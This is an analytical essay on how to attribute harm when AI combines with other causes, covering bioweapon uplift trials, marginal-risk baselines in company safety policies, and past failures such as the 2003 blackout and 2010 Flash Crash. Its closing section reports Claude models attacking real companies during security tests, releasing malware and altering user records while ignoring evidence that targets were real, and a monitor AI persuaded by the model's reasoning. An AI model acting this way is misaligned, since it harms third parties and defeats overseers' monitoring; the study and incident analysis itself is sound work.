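Older and newer grids need separate tables. If heat brings down only the old grids and AI-assisted attacks bring down only the new ones, the combined figures could look like "both added". Investigators should also record what the attackers used AI for, as the evidence from Madagascar suggests. If using AI to find a flaw in the control system and using it to translate an email are both counted as "AI", the effect of the first could be hidden.

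Even a clear result of 60 would not show whether AI amplified the effect of the heat or the heat amplified the effect of AI, because both descriptions refer to the same 30 extra blackouts. To choose between them, investigators would need to know the mechanism, such as whether the AI system had picked out the substations under the most strain.

With only one blackout to explain, investigators would have to rely on physical evidence. If AI was enough by itself, the attack should have cut off the city even if the transformers had been cool and lightly loaded. If heat was enough by itself, the transformers should have been failing before the breakers opened. If the two causes only added to the damage, there should be two separate failures, with heat blacking out one district and the attack another. If one cause amplified the other, the transformers should have been able to withstand either the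 heat or the extra load but not both, and there should be evidence that the group could not have created that load with ordinary tools.

### The "second species" argument

Some writers cite the megafauna as evidence that AI could endanger humanity. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), an entry on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, gives the reasoning. It argues that people dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because people have superior cognitive abilities. If another "species" appeared with still greater abilities, people would therefore lose control of the future, and the future would lose most of its value. The entry also argues that AI will become that species. It quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who considers this the most succinct argument for AI risk but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

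*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post by kpurens on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to the extinct megafauna. It argues that people caused extinctions on every continent they inhabited, that the extinctions came suddenly after people arrived, and that climate change was not the primary cause. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which is skeptical of the danger, notes that discussions of AI's existential risk often suggest that more intelligent species "naturally" drive less intelligent ones to extinction.

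The general argument hardly depends on what killed the mammoths. People now decide how much land gorillas and elephants have, and that would be true even if climate change had caused every extinction at the end of the ice age. The extinct megafauna are further evidence only if people were at least a but-for cause of their extinction. That is still disputed, and Stewart and colleagues describe scientific opinion on the causes as deeply divided.

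People need not have been the only cause, or even the larger one. Andrea Cardini argues in *Destructive by nature?* that their role was "decisive" even if they acted only in combination with a changing climate, because most of the animals would have survived without people. But if the animals died out because of the two causes combined, the comparison with AI suggests only that a more capable newcomer is dangerous to a population already under stress. It leaves open whether the newcomer is dangerous to a healthy one.

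The claim that people caused the extinctions quickly is weaker. Svenning and colleagues hold people responsible for the extinctions, but they say the "blitzkrieg" version of overkill is clearly inadequate because people and large animals often coexisted for thousands of years. Anyone who uses the megafauna to predict how quickly AI might cause harm is therefore relying on a version that even some supporters of overkill reject.

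Madagascar's farmers did far more damage than its foragers, though there is no reason to think they were more intelligent. This fits an objection listed by AI Impacts, that people may owe their dominance to culture and shared knowledge rather than to individual intelligence. AI Impacts also points out in the same entry that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. These objections count against treating intelligence as enough by itself, but they are less reassuring about AI, because AI systems can also store knowledge and pass it on.

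The foragers may have done little harm because there were few of them and they depended on wild animals. If so, the animals were safe only while people lived that way. Similarly, a long period in which capable AI caused little harm would be weak evidence of safety if people then began using it very differently or on a much larger scale.

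## How can a forecast estimate what AI adds to an existing danger?

Criminals broke into computer networks, and a few groups tried to make biological weapons, long before AI could help them. To predict what AI will add, a forecaster has to estimate how large the danger would be without it. Marginal risk is the danger with an AI system minus the danger with the tools people already have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this comparison with the practice in most mature safety-critical industries, where engineers ask whether the risk that remains after safety measures is acceptable in itself.

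*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to calculate marginal risk, the risk that AI adds. Analysts write out a scenario and estimate each quantity in it for a world without language models, relying heavily on past cases and the frequency of similar events. They then repeat the estimates with AI and compare the results with this baseline. Loss of control over an AI system can't happen without AI, so it has no such baseline and all of its risk is marginal.

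### Which baseline?

Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster would be 1% without AI, 1.8% if people had only the freely available AI models, and 1.9% if they also had last year's commercial models. A company then releases a new model, and the chance rises to 2%.

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Increase with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 1.0 point |
| Freely available models only | 1.8% | 0.2 points |
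| All of last year's models | 1.9% | 0.1 points |

All three increases are correct, but they measure different effects. The full point is the effect of AI as a whole, 0.2 points is the effect of commercial models, and 0.1 points is the effect of this release. A company deciding whether to release the model would reasonably use the 0.1-point figure, because it can't withdraw models that other people already have. Some AI laws make a similar allowance for information that is already public. A government deciding how much to spend on protection against the disaster needs the full-point figure.

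Small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. If the risk starts at 1% and ten successive models each add 0.1 percentage points, it doubles to 2%, yet no developer reports an increase of more than 0.1 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that developers use many different baselines, including human performance and competitors' models.

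A baseline that includes competitors' models is particularly misleading. If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and the risk rises from 1% to 2% whether one or both are available, the increase is overdetermined. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing, even though removing both would halve the risk. A forecast that gives a marginal figure for one model should therefore also give one for all AI models combined.

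### Trials with and without AI

Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system than with other available tools. The most reliable way to measure it is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

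Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers calculate that, because so few people finished, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they added afterward, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with AI reached the step. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

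AI helped much more with problems that people could solve on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study was not fully randomized, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned, and a few people found some of the questions online. These flaws alone are unlikely to explain such a large effect.

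Differences in the kind of work probably explain most of the gap between these results. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn from a video than from text. Novices may also fail to notice when an AI model recommends the wrong materials, as the models in the laboratory trial often did.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial that tested planning rather than laboratory work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and report that it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Even with a better plan, though, a group would still be far from having a weapon.

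Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, or practical skill learned by doing, as a barrier to would-be attackers. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. This is only one case, and it did not involve biology, but it suggests that the success rate of typical volunteers is a poor guide to what the most determined person in a million could do.

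AI has also improved since the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites evaluations in which AI agents could choose and operate specialized biological software, at least for initial tasks. The Forum, an industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial, thinks such agents may reduce the expertise people need. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

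Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) tries to judge uplift in cybersecurity from real cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. It considers how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of what each group did. Unlike the volunteers in a trial, these people were trying to cause harm. But there was no control group, so Anthropic had to judge what the same attackers would have achieved without AI.

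### From a task to a catastrophe

A trial measures success on a task, while a threat model needs the probability of a catastrophe. Getting from one to the other takes several inferences:

1. **From separate tasks to a whole project.** In the laboratory trial, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project.
2. **From volunteers to attackers.** Attackers may have more training, time and motivation than volunteers, but they also have to work in secret.
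3. **From ability to intent.** Most people who could cause a catastrophe would never try.
4. **From an attempt to a release.** Suppliers may refuse an order, police may intervene, or the attackers may give up.
5. **From a release to a catastrophe.** The number of deaths depends on how quickly doctors notice the outbreak and how well governments, hospitals and the public respond.

When AI makes one task much easier for attackers, the probability of a catastrophe could rise a lot if that task was the main obstacle, but it could barely change if another step still stops nearly everyone.

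*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert estimates to calculate how much AI might add to the risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that AI also helps them plan an attack. Under those assumptions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The expected increase in deaths is 12,000 a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

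The result depends heavily on the assumed gain of 10 points. In the laboratory trial, the completion rate was slightly lower with AI than without it. At the top of the 95% range for the three central tasks, AI would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 17%, a gain of just over 10 points. The trial therefore does not support the assumption but does not quite rule it out, even for models from 2025. The comparison is rough because most participants were still undergraduates and some of the tasks were simpler than the real work.

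### What a trial holds fixed

Everyone in the laboratory trial worked in the same building during the same summer. This lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to AI, but they can't learn how the effect would change in a war or a pandemic. The trial didn't vary public health, defenses against an attack, political tension or the number of people who want to cause harm.

In the invented example below, AI doubles the yearly chance that someone releases a dangerous pathogen. War makes a release more likely to become a catastrophe, because hospitals are full and governments are distracted. War may also increase the number of people who want to attack.

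| Conditions | Chance of a release without AI | Chance of a release with AI | Chance that a release becomes a catastrophe | Risk of catastrophe added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1% | 2% | 10% | 0.1 points |
| War, same number of attackers | 1% | 2% | 60% | 0.6 points |
| War, three times as many attackers | 3% | 6% | 60% | 1.8 points |

A perfect trial would measure the same twofold uplift in every row. Yet AI adds 18 times as much risk in the last row as in peacetime, because its effect multiplies those of the other causes, as in the earlier four-cell table for AI and war. A forecaster who combined the uplift from a trial with peacetime figures for everything else would therefore understate the risk AI could add in a war.

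Another stressor can also make AI matter less. Governments at war might restrict access to AI, or a state might recruit human experts who don't need AI. If a health system had already collapsed so far that an ordinary outbreak would become a catastrophe, an additional attack might change little.

Conditions outside a trial change, even in peacetime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Those safeguards can lapse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months. This applied to contractors rather than the general public, but a forecaster who assumed that every conversation had the same protection would have been wrong.

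The number of people who intend to cause harm is even harder to estimate. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. This is evidence that some people try, but it doesn't show how many would have tried without AI.

Defenders can use AI too. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, recommends using AI to screen orders for synthetic genetic material and look for early signs of an epidemic. Suppose AI doubled the chance of a peacetime release from 1% to 2%, but these systems cut the chance that a release becomes a catastrophe from 10% to 4%. The overall risk would fall from 0.1% (1% × 10%) to 0.08% (2% × 4%). But people would lose this protection when they most needed it if war disabled the detection systems.

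### Baselines in company safety policies

For one of its thresholds, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still current in early December, compares new models with those available at a fixed date. The threshold concerns AI that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons, in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means.

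A fixed baseline date protects against overlooking gradual increases in risk, because each new model is compared with the same baseline, however capable its predecessors were. But conditions in 2023 become harder to reconstruct every year. The laboratory trial already had to block AI summaries in search engines to create a group without AI.

The policy also allows comparisons with competitors. It defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that Anthropic's systems pose relatively less risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The company explains the change by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A critic could answer that every developer can make this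 argument about the others.

Anthropic now requires its regular Risk Reports to analyze the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as from the chief executive. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the August 2026 report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk, but worries that the threshold for new weapons now depends only on whether AI can replace scarce experts.

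Another of Anthropic's thresholds requires the company to attribute a cause. Anthropic could cross it if AI progress became twice as fast as would be expected without significant help from AI, and if automation could plausibly account for much of that doubling. The policy contrasts automation with other factors, such as more staff or more computing power. These causes could easily interact, since automated researchers can run more experiments when they have more computing power. It would then be hard to divide the speedup between them, just as it is hard to divide a catastrophe between AI and war.

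OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had a section on marginal risk since at least the April 2025 version. The company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk has changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Without that promise, two companies could each cite the other's releases as a reason to relax their rules further. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

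Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) is meant to identify the capabilities at which a model could pose severe risks. The company calls the main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the new version adds lower "tracked" levels in some areas. To estimate marginal risk, someone must also judge what people could have done without the model. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement but objects that the framework relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

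### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can also estimate the final risk directly. In a conditional forecast, they estimate the chance of an event assuming something else is true. For example, they might estimate the risk of an epidemic if AI reaches a certain level of skill, and again if it does not.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, which rose to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That assumption was plausible. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which an AI model beat 94% of individual expert virologists on a test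 of this kind.

On these figures, the new capabilities add 1.2 percentage points to the risk, and their attributable fraction is 80%. The baseline may already include some help from weaker AI, so this is not necessarily the effect of AI as a whole. The estimate may also be confounded, because laboratory equipment may be cheaper by the time AI can match the best virologists, and some forecasters may have included the effect of that. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling forecasters to assume that everything except AI stays the same.

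Such forecasts are hard to check, because even at a risk of 1.5% a year, decades could easily pass without an epidemic. Forecasts about trials are easier to check. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, experts and leading forecasters predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The forecasters overestimated both how easy the tasks were and how much AI would help, which is a reason to treat the jump from 0.3% to 1.5% with caution.

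The epidemic study varied AI's capabilities and the safeguards against misuse, but not war or any other outside stressor. To estimate how AI and war interact, forecasters would have to answer four questions about the same event and period. One forecaster's answers might look like this:

| Yearly chance of the epidemic | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI capabilities | 0.2% | 0.6% |
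| With the AI capabilities | 0.5% | 3.0% |

If the chance of a major war in any year is 10%, the overall risk is 0.24% without the capabilities and 0.75% with them. Of the 0.51 percentage points that AI adds, 0.24 come from war years, so a study that asked only about peacetime would miss nearly half of AI's effect. A forecaster who gave these answers but put the overall risk with AI at 0.5% would be inconsistent and would have to revise at least one estimate.

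Since AI may also make war more likely, the forecaster should estimate the chance of war separately with and without the capabilities.

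## How have investigators explained failures in which automation was one cause?

A forecaster can estimate a danger with and without AI, in war and in peace, but investigators see only the combination of causes that occurred and must work out what would have happened under the others. They have not yet had to do this for an AI catastrophe. They have, however, explained smaller failures in which automation was one of several causes, including a blackout, a market crash and a series of AI security tests that reached real companies.

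### The blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, the power failed across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), some parts of the United States had no electricity for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The trouble began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. At 2:14 p.m. a programming fault stalled its alarm software, and the operators' screens did not show that it had stalled. When a neighboring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly shut off, the operators had no alarm to match the report. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into trees and shut down, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Their power moved to smaller lines, which began to fail too. Soon after 4:05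 another major line shut down under the extra load, and within minutes the failures had spread across the Northeast.

The final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), gives four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own system.
- Its operators did not recognize that the system was deteriorating.
- It had let trees grow too close to its lines.
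- The regional organizations responsible for reliability did not give effective help as events unfolded.

The second group covers the software fault only through the company's failures to have backup tools and a procedure for keeping operators aware of whether their monitoring tools worked. The fault itself is not on the list. The investigators had defined causes in terms of the organizations whose duty was to anticipate what could go wrong. They therefore blamed poor management of reactive power, which keeps up the voltage on a grid, and denied that a shortage of it was a cause in itself. OGJ's *Task force* (2004), a trade press summary, still listed the shortage as a cause. A definition based on duties helps to decide who should fix what, but it doesn't show how much difference the faulty software made.

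The investigators ruled out some possible causes by calculating that at 3:05, just before the first of the three lines failed, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of that line. The Task Force concluded that no earlier electrical condition, such as low voltage or an unavailable generator, was a direct cause of the blackout. The weather was hot but normal for August, and operators had managed higher demand before. This shows that the earlier conditions were not enough to bring the grid down. It is weaker evidence that they were unnecessary, because a grid that can survive one failure may not survive three, and with a larger reserve it might have survived the third.

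The investigators also calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the final line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. That was more than a fifth of the area's demand that afternoon, so the operators would have had to black out many of their own customers on purpose. The operators had too little emergency training, and FirstEnergy could not show that it had an effective plan for cutting demand by hand. Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to act, but nobody can calculate whether they would have taken it.

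FirstEnergy objected that events on one company's system could not explain so large a blackout. The official list of causes also changed as the analysis went on. The final report added the finding that FirstEnergy misunderstood its own system. It also dropped two of the interim report's alleged violations of the industry's reliability standards and added three new ones.

### Reason's aligned gaps

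The British psychologist James Reason developed the best-known way of describing such accidents in *Human Error* (1990) and later work. An organization has successive defences, such as maintenance, alarms, trained staff and outside supervision. Each has gaps, which Reason compared to the holes in slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the gaps line up. The gaps can be active failures, which are mistakes by the people at the controls, or latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers created long before.

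Both latent conditions and active failures contributed to the blackout. The overgrown trees were a latent condition. An active failure occurred at MISO, which coordinated the region's grid, when an analyst turned off a monitoring tool's automatic runs to repair the tool and forgot to turn them back on. The blackout might have stopped in Ohio if the trees had been cut back properly, the alarms had worked or MISO had helped promptly.

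Picturing defences as slices with gaps that line up by chance can make accidents look far too unlikely. Suppose that four defences each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a shared cause disables all four one time in 100, a joint failure is about 100 times as likely. In Ohio, three major lines failed within 36 minutes from a shared cause, neglected trees.

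An investigator could use Reason's model to estimate the software's contribution by comparing how often operators prevent a blackout with and without working alarms. The model can incorporate those figures but doesn't provide a way to obtain them. Used alone, it produces a list of gaps that counts a forgotten switch and a decade of neglect as one gap each.

### Leveson's missing constraints

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when no part has failed. In Leveson's approach, safety depends on controllers that enforce constraints, or limits on how a system may behave. A controller can be a person, program, company or regulator. Each relies on a picture of the system it controls, and on feedback to keep that picture accurate. Investigators who use this approach ask which constraint the system broke, who was supposed to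 enforce it, and why their decisions made sense to them at the time. They do not look for a single root cause, because where to stop searching is arbitrary.

For the blackout, one constraint was that the grid must be able to survive the loss of any single part and, after losing one, must regain that ability within 30 minutes. FirstEnergy's operators did not enforce this constraint because their picture of the grid was out of date. MISO lacked some of the live data it needed and had limited authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed MISO's agreement. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) wrote the standards but had no power to enforce them, and only Congress could give it that power. An investigation limited to the trees or the alarm software would have missed these problems.

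Leveson's approach explains better than Reason's how the causes were connected, but it does not measure how much each one contributed. It can show that the software misinformed the operators, but not how likely they were to act on accurate information. Investigators who know that an accident happened can also find a missing constraint at almost any level, up to the legislature, so they would need a further test to tell which of those constraints would have prevented the accident.

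### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices, already falling because of worries about Greek debt, collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day at its lowest point. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate the markets, published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September.

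The account begins at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon began reselling them. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

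This trading raised the market's volume, so the program sold faster. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If traders doubled the total by passing the same contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 18,000, though no new buyers had arrived. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price then steadied and rose.

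The regulators attributed the crash to a combination of a nervous market, a large sale by a badly designed program, and fast traders who amplified the sale's effect. They did not say how much each contributed. CME Group, which runs the exchange, disputed the emphasis on the sale, pointing out that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in E-Minis and that the company sold more than half of its contracts while the price was recovering. This is good evidence that the order was not sufficient by itself to cause the crash. But the order could still have been a but-for cause, since the same sale could do much more damage when few people are willing to buy.

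In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records of every E-Mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They identified 16 accounts that traded as high-frequency traders and found that their behavior did not change during the fall. An earlier version of the study concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile by how they responded to the selling.

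The regulators and the study agree more than newspaper accounts suggested, because the finding that high-frequency traders' behavior "did not change" only compares it with the same traders' behavior on an ordinary day. It cannot show what would have happened without them. A trader who always resells within seconds may do no harm on an ordinary day but a good deal of harm when somebody is selling $4 billion of contracts. To measure how much high-frequency trading contributed, investigators would need to know who would have bought the contracts without it, and at what price.

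Nearly five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London whom the regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned. Sarao had used a program to place very large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them, a practice called spoofing, which makes other traders think that prices are about to fall. At times on May 6, these orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible offers to sell E-Minis. The CFTC held that they had helped to create the imbalance between sellers and buyers that led to the crash.

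Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge imposed a year of home detention. The plea does not establish that Sarao caused the crash, because neither offense required proof of that. Sarao had switched the program off about a minute before the steepest part of the fall, and had used similar methods on many days when no crash followed. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, judged it highly unlikely that the spoofing caused the crash. They simulated the market and found that a large sell order could have been enough to produce a crash under that day's conditions, but this does not rule out a smaller contribution from Sarao.

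Leveson's approach suits this case better than Reason's. The selling program did what the company had set it to do, and the fast traders' computers worked normally. The market lacked a constraint on how quickly a program could sell into a falling price. The exchange's five-second pause acted as one, and the recovery that followed suggests that the fall had been causing further selling.

### When Claude entered real systems

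Anthropic found in its records that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. In these tests, a model tries to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Claude Opus 4.7 took and altered a real company's user records. An unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also entered outside systems.

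*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, distinguishes several causes of four incidents. One was a misconfiguration that left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, which would make the misconfiguration a but-for cause of all four.

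The instructions were another cause. All four sets stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, and none stated which systems it was allowed to attack. The false statement gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. But belief in a simulation can explain only the two incidents involving Mythos 5 and the research model. Opus 4.7 recognized in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, and assumed it had permission. The version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a second misconfiguration prevented it.

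The models also disregarded evidence that contradicted their instructions. Anthropic showed each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in only three cases, or about 1%. Its instructions did not change during the incident, so they cannot fully explain why it became less willing to acknowledge possible real-world harm after committing to a plan.

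Anthropic changed its mind about how to weigh these causes. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had believed, arguably with reason, that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now describes the misconfiguration as the proximate cause, which exposed a second failure, misaligned behavior that Anthropic's pre-release checks had missed.

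The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four independent model failures, because one company had built all four test environments. The shared supplier explains why all four models had the opportunity, but not what they did with it.

In a separate British test, the testers deliberately gave the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which included runs of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such behavior therefore does not require a misconfiguration, though it does require internet access.

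Reason's model fits these incidents fairly well, and Anthropic describes its own safety measures as layers. One latent condition dates from training. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, and another version without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior.

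But the defences were not independent. Anthropic later tested a monitor, itself an AI model, on the records of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Mythos 5's argument that nothing was real had persuaded the monitor too, so one failure had caused another. In Leveson's terms, the monitor had taken its picture of the situation from the system it was supposed to control.

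### Replaying an incident

A harmful action does not by itself prove that a model is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that researchers who looked further into worrying behavior have mostly found benign explanations. With software, they can return to a moment in the record, change one thing, and run the same model again many times. Anthropic could rerun the system that had acted, whereas paleoecologists studying mammoth hunting could only rerun a simulation of mammoths.

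| Model | What Anthropic changed | What it measured | Original record | Changed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Acted outside the test | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the permitted targets just before the action | Stopped | 0% | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped | 0% | 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | Acted against the company | 69% | 67% |
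| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | Acted against the company | 69% | 23% |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | Stopped within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |

The replays distinguish causes that looked alike in the original records. More evidence that the company was real barely changed Opus 4.7's behavior, but a notice forbidding access changed it a lot, so its mistake was about permission. With the same added evidence, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

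In July, Anthropic noted that the research model stopped its attack once it recognized that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run was probably a lucky one.

These results come close to the probability of necessity. Anthropic decided which records to change, so confounding is not a problem. The notice reduced Opus 4.7's actions against the company by two thirds, from 69% to 23%. It reduced the more serious ones, such as changing data, by 90%, from 20.8% to 2.1%. The missing notice therefore has a larger attributable fraction if the harm is defined as damage to the company than if it is defined as any unauthorized contact.

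Investigators can also replace the model. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 15%, and Claude Opus 5 never. The choice of model therefore accounts for about four fifths of the risk at that point if the alternative is Mythos 5.1, and all of it if the alternative is Opus 5. Isolating the test from the internet would also have removed all of that risk, so the fractions add up to more than 100%, as they do with AI and war. The fractions do not carry over to other incidents, since Opus 5 almost always went ahead when it replaced the research model in another.

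A replay has limits even when the software is identical. It starts partway through, so everything that the model or another model had already done is fixed in place. The replay is partly meant to explain Mythos 5's tendency to continue what it had begun, but a replay that starts late presupposes that tendency. The replay also doesn't rerun the outside world, so for longer replays Anthropic had another Claude model invent the real systems' responses.

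The change itself can have side effects. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the target was real into the research model's reasoning, the model stopped every time. But inserting neutral words also raised the rate at which it stopped, from 5.5% to 14%. Some of the effect of any insertion may therefore come from the interruption rather than the content.

Estimating the chance of stopping over a whole incident from the chance at one moment is also hard. If the research model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If instead each run either stops early or never does, the chance would stay near 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

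Anthropic tried to avoid some of these problems by building simulated versions of the tests and running them from the beginning. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But whenever the newer models did harm, they had stated, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The program that ran the tests was also meant to provoke misbehavior, so these percentages do not estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

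Replaying works only for the parts of an accident that are software. Anthropic could rerun Claude thousands of times, but not the misunderstanding with Irregular that left the tests connected. Investigators of the 2003 blackout could recalculate the flow of electricity but could not test what FirstEnergy's operators would have done with working alarms. An investigation of a larger catastrophe could therefore produce precise figures for the AI system and none for the people around it, and readers might then assume that the AI system was the most important cause because it was the best measured.

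### Who investigates?

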